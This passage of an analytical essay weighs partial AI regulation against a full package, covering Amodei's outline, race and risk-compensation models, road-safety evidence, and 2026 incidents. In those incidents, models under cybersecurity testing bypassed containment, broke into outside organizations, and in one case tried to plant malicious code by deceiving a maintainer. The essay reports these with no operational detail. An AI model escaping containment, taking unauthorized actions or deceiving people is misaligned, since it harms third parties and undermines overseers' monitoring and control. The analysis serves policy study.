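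Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, also combines great alarm with support for early, limited measures. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates that the chance of an AI takeover is about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His proposals range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance it needs to slow down more sharply later. On this view, governments use the early measures to develop that security and governance.

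### Amodei's outline

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. The fullest summary is a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
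2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
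5. Regulators would block models that passed set levels of capability without a matching improvement in safety. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no figures.

The fourth principle aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each generation speeds up the next. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

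Amodei wants several other safeguards alongside the five. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they complied with the federal rules. He also asks Congress for three bills on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). So he too argues for a package, which, unlike a single duty to test, would include the power to act on a bad result and would apply to models before their release. It would still be partial, since the rules would cover only frontier developers.

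Amodei calls the five principles an early outline and says that effective legislation needs "at least" these elements, but he doesn't claim that they would be sufficient. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slower progress would give work on risk prevention time to keep up. His confidence that a slower pace can work rests on an older belief that the danger from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

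He calls a pause or a stop infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that stopping would give up great benefits, for example in medicine. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz finds these reasons incomplete. The first applies to a pause that binds American companies but not China, so he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, they disagree largely about whether countries can enforce such a pause. If he wouldn't, his case depends on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of that belief, or of how Anthropic would notice if it was wrong.

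### A full package

Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, responded to the outline by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, their bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until there were comprehensive federal rules. Waiting for a full package usually means having no rules until it is ready. The pause is meant to avoid this by stopping the dangerous work in the meantime. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, and it would restrict companies far more than a testing requirement would.

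Critics of the outline argue that it would let the most dangerous activity continue. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, said that the waiting periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing down isn't enough when the driver can't see the edge.

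Häggström directs most of his criticism at the 14-day wait that Anthropic voluntarily adopted as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, and six of the proposed legal waits would total 360 to 540 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models. The value of the longer wait depends on what safety researchers could achieve in a year or so.

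Another objection is that required tests may not give anyone the power to act on the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every new model on time. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the major companies already test their models, so a law that only requires testing adds little unless failing a test has consequences.

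Amodei's outline answers that objection by letting regulators block a model. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that this power would help. Common Dreams reports their argument that model-by-model decisions will fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with an official stamp of approval. Such false assurance could leave people less safe than no rule would if investors, customers or politicians relaxed. Westover and Sheffield are warning about what could happen. To show that the rule would reduce overall safety, they would need to show that carelessness caused by the approvals did more harm than blocking models prevented.

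Rules that cover only public releases also miss the development stage, however strict their tests are. The AI cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened while companies were developing and testing unreleased models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) therefore call for legal measures covering development in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*.

Those attacks also bear on the argument about warning signs. A partial rule that works by making danger visible depends on governments responding, so better reporting would do little for a government that already has alarming evidence and lacks the will to use it. The summer's attacks were already public in mid-September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still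 Can*, says governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose an even broader package, with a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing, competition and data protection rules together. They compare American technology policy to hastily patched software, where each addition makes the next one harder to make. But they accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today, even if those rules leave out most of the problem.

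Other critics also concede a good deal. Mowshowitz thinks it is good to require risk assessments, and strongly agrees with Amodei about preserving state laws and liability. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, supports many of the proposals, and his main doubt is whether Anthropic will fight for them. On the other side, Dickens accepts that weak rules are unlikely to prevent extinction by themselves. Amodei accepts that voluntary action isn't enough, because one company that refuses to take part could endanger the public. He also promises to work for "as much of items 1-5 as possible", so he would apparently accept part of his package if Congress refused the rest.

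### Four disputed questions

**Do rivals offset the gain?** A rule that slows one developer may help another that it doesn't bind. Amodei answers this concern with export controls and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Dickens points out that American companies face pressure mostly from each other, which export controls don't change. The concern is greater for a national ban than for a duty to publish test results, because a ban gives up more of the lead if other countries carry on.

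**Does a measure do harm when other safeguards are missing?** Dickens generally argues that a measure achieves little when another safeguard is missing. People still learn something from a test without a shutdown rule, for example. Westover and Sheffield think an official approval based on unreliable knowledge could make matters worse. The invented country's tests on open machines could also do harm, even if nobody were falsely reassured. The answer may well vary by measure, since protecting whistleblowers does not require anyone to run a dangerous model.

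**Does a partial law displace other protection?** Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set a minimum standard. In June, Anthropic proposed a narrower role for the states, leaving them free to regulate matters outside the safety functions that a federal law covered. Bullock says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. A law containing several of Amodei's principles could therefore affect overall protection very differently depending on which state laws Congress agreed to override in order to pass it.

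The choice between partial steps and a full package depends partly on how long a package would take to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the government to back a ban on superintelligence, and it replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Yet many supporters of strong rules think there is very little time. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari's view that action can't wait until 2027. Given such a short deadline, some would pass whatever can pass now, while others would spend the remaining time on the only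 measures they think could prevent a catastrophe.

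## How rival developers respond to a partial rule

A rule that makes AI development safer may still bring the public little benefit if companies use the improvement to build more powerful and riskier models. Competition encourages this, because a company that uses the whole gain for safety may lose to a rival that uses it to develop faster. Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, one recent experiment and the much longer record of road safety.

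### When safety becomes cheaper

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle that the model explains. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values, and every relevant company and government learns about it, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

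1. Each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. For any level of safety there is a maximum performance it can reach, and going further means accepting more risk.
2. Higher performance improves the company's chance of beating its rivals, but a disaster would destroy what it hoped to win.
3. A discovery makes safety cheaper, so a system with the same performance is now less risky.
4. Extra performance now costs less in added risk, so each company pushes further. Its rivals do the same, and all of them may end up taking more risk without anyone gaining a lead.

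A made-up example with simple formulas shows how large the offset can be. Two equal companies compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a performance level p, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, which leaves both companies with nothing. The chance of avoiding one is e^(−p/S), where S measures how good the available safety methods are. The first company's expected payoff is therefore:

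p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × e^(−p₁/S)

When the companies have equal performance p, a little more performance raises a company's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2p). It also lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster at a proportional rate of 1/S, where S measures how good safety methods are. Each company stops adding performance when the two rates are equal, at p = S/2. The risk of disaster is then 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%, whatever the value of S. If safety methods become twice as good, the companies double their performance and the public is no safer.

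This can't go on forever, because at some point more performance becomes impossible or far too expensive. Suppose that limit is p = 1.

| Quality of safety methods (S) | Performance chosen | Risk if performance had stayed at 0.5 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 1 | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 12% | 22% |
| 8 | 1 | 6% | 12% |

Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the original model. Small improvements may not reduce risk until companies reach the limit of performance, after which every improvement does. Safety work may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can, while cautious companies have room to speed up.

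The offset is only partial if some of the danger does not depend on performance. Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster is e^(−(0.2 + p)/S), where 0.2 is a fixed danger. If S doubles from 1 to 2 and the companies do not change their behaviour, risk falls from 50% to 30%. But the companies still double their performance, so risk falls only to 45%.

Risk can also rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition.

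*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a model in which better safety methods can increase the risk of catastrophe even when a laboratory has no competitors. The laboratory chooses a level of capability C to maximize e^(−C/S) × (C + k), where S measures the quality of its safety methods and k measures how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. If k and S are both 1, the laboratory builds nothing and the risk is zero. If S rises to 2, it chooses C = 1, with a 39% risk of catastrophe, and if S rises to 4, the risk is 53%. The post calls this risk compensation too, although the laboratory's response more than offsets the gain in safety.

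The result depends on the formula for survival, and the post doesn't claim that it describes AI. If k is zero, the offset is exact. If k is negative, meaning the laboratory would rather risk everything than live without AI, better safety methods reduce the risk.

In both models, compensation occurs only if companies are holding back for safety. A reader of the post objected that AI companies were not holding back, so safety work was simply good. The post's author largely agreed about the present, but thought restraint could become important once AI offered both enormous benefits and large dangers. By late 2026, Anthropic had delayed a model and adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which suggests that at least one company could have moved faster.

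Whether a law has this problem depends on what it regulates. In the two-company example, a law that requires better safety methods, raising S from 1 to 2, leaves the risk of disaster at 39%. A law that limits performance to 0.5 also leaves it at 39%, because the companies had already chosen that level. Both laws together reduce it to 22%. A rule that directly limited the risk would also work, but only if the regulator could measure it.

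### What rivals learn from published results

Requiring companies to publish test results changes what they know about one another. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how such knowledge affects safety when two states race to build a dangerous military technology. Much of the reasoning also applies to companies.

Each side has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety reduces its performance in the race, which is k = x − s. The first side wins with probability:

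e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead matters. If m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so the outcome is almost entirely luck. If m is 6, the same lead gives 65%. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that affects both sides. If it works, the winner receives 1 and the loser 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much losing hurts.

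If both sides know each other's capability and the better performer is certain to win, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leader be completely safe, but the risk of disaster is 50% at a gap of 0.45 and 90% at a gap of 0.09. Rivals therefore take fewer safety precautions when they discover that their capabilities are close than when they discover that they are far apart.

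Most races are less clear-cut. In the main example, where enmity is high, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is above 6. Below that, cutting corners on safety improves the odds of winning too little to justify the risk, even for close rivals, and the calming effect is stronger.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and American analysts believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, a real demonstration by a close rival, also set off a race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. By contrast, most countries that could build nuclear weapons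 but know they are far behind have chosen not to. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they are not a test of it.

In the missile case, the Americans acted on a false belief because Khrushchev made a public claim that nobody could check. Laws that let companies assess themselves could mislead rivals in the same way if companies publish test results that no outsider has verified. A legislature worried about spurring close competitors could have companies report capability results to a regulator in confidence and publish only their safety measures, which would give the regulator the same information while revealing less to rivals.

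*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a new model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance. In the model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace. A company that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is holding back too.

In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that openness seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which an earlier model had not predicted. Where companies already publish so much, a legal duty to publish would add little to what rivals know, whether that knowledge improves safety or reduces it.

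In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. With AI, a company in second place can also do harm. This weakens everyone's incentive to be careful, because each company bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only part of the risk. The paper gives a formula for when neither side knows its own capability. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and η is 0.9, each side puts in 45% less safety effort than when only the winner matters.

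### When penalties help

If companies race because rivals do, a government could penalize unsafe development. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when such penalties would leave the participants better off. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that earn the most.

One model assumes that each company develops AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe companies move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose all their gains. When one company of each kind competes for a large, near-term prize, the unsafe one always reaches it first.

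In this model, unsafe companies develop s times as fast as safe ones, and each has a probability p of losing its earnings. If everyone is unsafe, companies earn on average s(1 − p) times as much as they would if everyone were safe, so safe development is better for the group when p is above 1 − 1/s. But a single unsafe company among safe ones takes the whole prize instead of half, so safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe companies are 50% faster, safe development is better for the group when p is above 33%, but it spreads only when p is above 78%.

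| Risk of a setback | Best for the group | What companies do | Effect of a penalty on unsafe development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can reduce welfare |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Can raise welfare |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

In the middle range of risk, companies would all do better if they were all safe, but any company that went first would lose out. If the prize is very far away, everyday earnings matter more than winning, and safe companies do well over a wider range of risks.

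The basic model measures social welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race. In the low-risk range, a penalty lowers welfare by slowing profitable innovation, but it still prevents setbacks, so this result is not an example of a rule that reduces safety. Counting harm to outsiders could also change the welfare result. With a 20% risk of a setback and a 50% gain in speed, unsafe development gives companies 1.2 times the payoff of safe development. If each setback also caused the public a loss more than two-thirds as large as the company's own, safe development would be better overall, and a penalty might raise welfare in the range where the model shows it lowering welfare. Han and colleagues found the same zones when participants in the race shared the setback, but that still leaves out people outside the race.

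*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties with rewards. A company penalises an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, but this also slows the company itself. A penalty that stops the rival completely makes safe behaviour more likely to spread in all parts of the dilemma range, even if the company imposing it has to stop as well. Weaker penalties work in only part of that range.

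In the dilemma range, rewards for safe companies usually reduced unsafe development less than penalties did, but they didn't hold back innovation where risks were low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and stronger penalties when the risk is clearly high. A legislature concerned mainly with catastrophes that hurt outsiders has less reason to prefer rewards when the danger is unknown, because it would consider mistaken leniency worse than lost innovation.

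### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company in a technology race. Their analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

In each round, a player advanced one step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen unsafe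 development in every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither held up. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis done after these predictions failed, which makes them more likely to be due to chance.

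The clearest pattern was that players imitated each other. When two players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would switch to unsafe development were 83% to 90% higher if the other had just chosen unsafe development. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, this raises the probability of choosing unsafe development from 50% to about 65%. The evidence was strong in both full versions of the analysis (p = 0.001 and p = 0.002).

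The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% in one version, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and by 27% in the other, which was not significant (p = 0.113). The relationship also depended on the player's own last move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose it again.

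The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that companies copy unsafe rivals than to the idea that they cut corners because they are behind. If companies copy each other, a rule that makes one company visibly safer may also reduce the pressure on its rivals to take risks, even if the rule doesn't bind them. But the players were online volunteers in a short game, their setbacks hurt nobody else, and the experiment didn't include any regulation.

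### Rules that bind only some companies

National laws don't bind foreign developers, and laws on frontier models don't bind smaller developers. In these cases, the company outside the rule competes directly with the regulated one, whereas in Laufer's model it is a supplier or customer that can pass safety work along the chain.

The race between states illustrates what might happen. Suppose the leader is 0.9 ahead, η is 0.9, and the better performer is certain to win. That lead is large enough for the leader to be completely safe. If a rule binds only the leader and halves its lead without setting its level of safety, the leader cuts corners to stay in front and the risk of disaster rises to 50%. The same rule applied only to the runner-up would widen the gap and make the race safer. Both effects would be smaller if the better performer were less certain to win.

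*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a subsidy for one developer, which is close to the reverse of a rule that binds one developer. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and the subsidy makes computing power cheaper for one of them. Three of the results bear on partial rules.

- A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to concentrate on safety.
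- A small subsidy can lower safety when better performance makes a system much harder to make safe.
- Helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it.

Jensen and colleagues calculated these results for chosen sets of values. In their base case, any developer can cause a disaster, not just the winner. A rule that handicaps one company differs somewhat from a subsidy to the others because it may also require that company to be safer. Still, a government can't assume that favouring the more careful company improves safety, since the result depends on how far ahead that company gets.

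A company that restrains itself voluntarily faces the same problem. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) models companies or states that develop a risky technology for use against one another. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict the technology. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but put the player at a disadvantage. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they all choose the same level of restrictions, even if some worry far more about the risk than others.

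Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge from its safety policy in February 2026, a change the publication Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

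Anthropic's condition fits the models, in which a company can be careful without falling behind only if it has a large lead. But the condition also makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, which is when the models predict the most danger. The argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't easily check whether a pause would have helped less careful rivals. Anthropic's later 14-day wait shows that competition didn't remove all restraint, though it was a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause would be.

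A company can't drop a legal duty when a rival catches up, as it could a pledge. If the law covers every serious competitor, none of them falls behind the others by complying. If it covers only one, that company still faces competitive pressure and may cut spending on safeguards that the law doesn't mention.

### The record of road safety

Cars offer the longest test of whether people offset a safety gain by taking more risk. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety devices that American law had required in cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman found that other changes, including more dangerous driving, cancelled virtually all of this gain, so the rules had not reduced deaths. His data over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars while more pedestrians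 died, and that non-fatal accidents increased. His comparison across states did not show this shift.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reached a very different result in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). Using data on seat belt use in all American jurisdictions, they found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by much less than the US government's road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. A rule can therefore achieve less than its sponsors expect even when people don't respond by taking more risks.

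One of these two studies found a nearly complete offset, and the other found no clear offset. According to Surf Wiki's encyclopedia article *Risk compensation*, the effect is usually small compared with the benefit of a safety measure, although it can occasionally increase risk. On roads, then, we should usually expect a partial offset or none.

AI companies may behave more like racing drivers than ordinary drivers, who gain little by arriving before the car in the next lane. *Notes on risk compensation* cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, as especially strong evidence of a large compensation effect. The tradeoff model predicts this, since a racing driver can use a car's added safety to improve the chance of winning. However, the fastest driver wins a race, while customers of AI companies may also pay for reliability.

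Howard Gruenspecht (1982), in *Differentiated Regulation*, studied emissions standards that applied only to new cars. Stricter standards raise the price of new cars, so owners keep their old, dirtier ones longer, and total emissions can rise in the short run.

Suppose 1,000 old cars each emit 10 units of pollution a year, and 100 owners are about to replace theirs with cars that emit 5. Total emissions would be 9,500 units. A new standard cuts emissions from new cars to 3 units but makes them more expensive, so only 60 owners replace their cars. The total is then 9,580 units, slightly more than without the standard. The standard lowers total emissions only later, once more of the old cars have worn out.

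An AI law that covers only models released after a certain date could have a similar effect if it makes new models more expensive and customers stay with older, less safe ones. Software doesn't wear out, so customers could put off replacing old models for longer than they do with cars. However, AI companies often withdraw old models within a few years, and a legislature could set a date by which any model still in use must meet the standard.

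## Mandatory evaluations without containment, security or access controls

A law that requires companies to test their models can raise risk even if no rival or customer changes its behaviour, because the tests themselves may be dangerous. The hypothetical law requires dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure the most harm a model could do rather than how it usually behaves. A model that refused every request would score zero on a hacking test however skilled it was, and that score would mislead people once a user found a way around the refusals.

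Companies train released models to refuse harmful requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block prohibited uses. Testers commonly switch the classifiers off for cybersecurity evaluations, and sometimes they use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which also lacks the safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company tests this way to measure what the underlying model can do, so that it can design suitable safeguards before release. It adds that this testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", but the invented law leaves containment up to the company.

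### Harm from the test itself

In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that models they were testing had acted against outsiders. Meta reported a similar incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI made the first disclosure. In July, during its internal cybersecurity evaluations, several models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and then those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an unreleased research model.

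OpenAI ran the tests on its own infrastructure, so it was responsible for containing the models. It had checked the isolated test environment beforehand but relied on it too much. The company already monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

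OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model that can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It is also separating risky work more strictly from the internet and writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest incident happened in April. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

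Two companies shared responsibility for containment. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the test environments, and Anthropic supplied the models and told them they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the companies. Anthropic says the mistake could have been exposed by testing every connection before the evaluations began, watching the runs live, or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

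Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures in how the models behaved. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

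Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions, which it sets out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these conditions, testers should give the model no internet access by default and verify this before each evaluation. They should tell the model which targets are off limits, monitor it live, and end any run that goes outside its limits.

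The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left internet access open during a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents (models that work through many steps on their own) took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

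AISI was responsible for containment and had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unauthorized activity began, and shut down all the runs within an hour. Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default, and AISI is introducing live monitoring.

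Containment failed at OpenAI because models broke through a barrier, at Anthropic because nobody knew that a connection was open, and at AISI because the testers had accepted a risk that had since grown. A rule that only required an isolated environment would not have prevented all three failures. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which examines the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, cautions that they don't establish how often such incidents happen or which controls work. But it does conclude that an evaluation should report its security arrangements, including the model's network access, the conditions for stopping and who must respond.

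### What a legal duty would add

As far as anyone has reported, no law required any of these tests, so they are evidence that testing can do harm, but not that mandatory testing does. A law requiring only these tests would have changed little, so a mandate adds risk through the extra tests it causes and through who runs them.

Suppose five specialist organizations test voluntarily, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a serious accident. Together they cause an average of 0.1 accidents a year. A law then requires another 20 organizations to test. These have less experience, and each has a 5% chance a year of causing an accident, so the average rises to 1.1. If the law also requires containment that prevents nine in ten accidents, the average falls to 0.11, about what it was before the law, even though five times as many organizations are testing. These numbers are invented, but they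 illustrate how containment rules could matter more under a mandate than when a few specialists test by choice.

Inexperienced testers might do better than this suggests, because smaller developers often have less capable models, which are less likely to escape. But the testers in 2026 were experienced. Irregular, for example, describes itself as the "first frontier security lab" (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Even so, incidents took from a few days (at AISI) to about seven months (Anthropic's January case) to discover, and an organization with no security team might never discover one.

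A mandate may also require companies to let outsiders test their models. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, outsiders can only send the model requests and see its answers, while at the highest they can examine its inner workings and receive comprehensive information about it. More access makes testers less likely to miss a danger, but it creates more security problems and requires more skill. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so it doesn't settle this tradeoff.

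Deadlines could make matters worse if a developer may release its model once the testing deadline has passed, as in the American framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined. Testers would then have a reason to start before they have checked the test environment. Yet a mandate could also improve containment, because a legislature could impose Anthropic's new conditions on everyone, not only on organizations that want to test Anthropic's models.

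### Would the dangers have appeared anyway?

Supporters of testing can reply that these incidents show it is working. AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. Without OpenAI's report, Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents, and the companies its models broke into might still not know. In an earlier statement about its work with AISI and the American testing body CAISI, Anthropic said that government testing had "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has reasons to praise the officials who test its products, but it also gave them the access to find faults.

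It is less clear that the same dangers would otherwise have reached the public, because the models ran in these tests without the safeguards that protect released versions. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of evaluation. These safeguards would probably have protected people using the released products.

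The reply is more convincing for models without such protection. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become similarly capable soon, and anyone running an open-source model can leave off the filters. A test might then give warning of an attack that no company could block.

Testers might also have learned much of this without using the real internet. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the setting was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. The most isolated tests may be too artificial to show how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences. A law would therefore have to let testers trade some isolation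 for realism without letting them ignore the risk.

The damage investigators have found so far is small compared with the catastrophes such tests are supposed to prevent, so it is hard to argue from the 2026 incidents that testing has made people less safe overall. But the damage might easily have been greater. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.

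### False assurance

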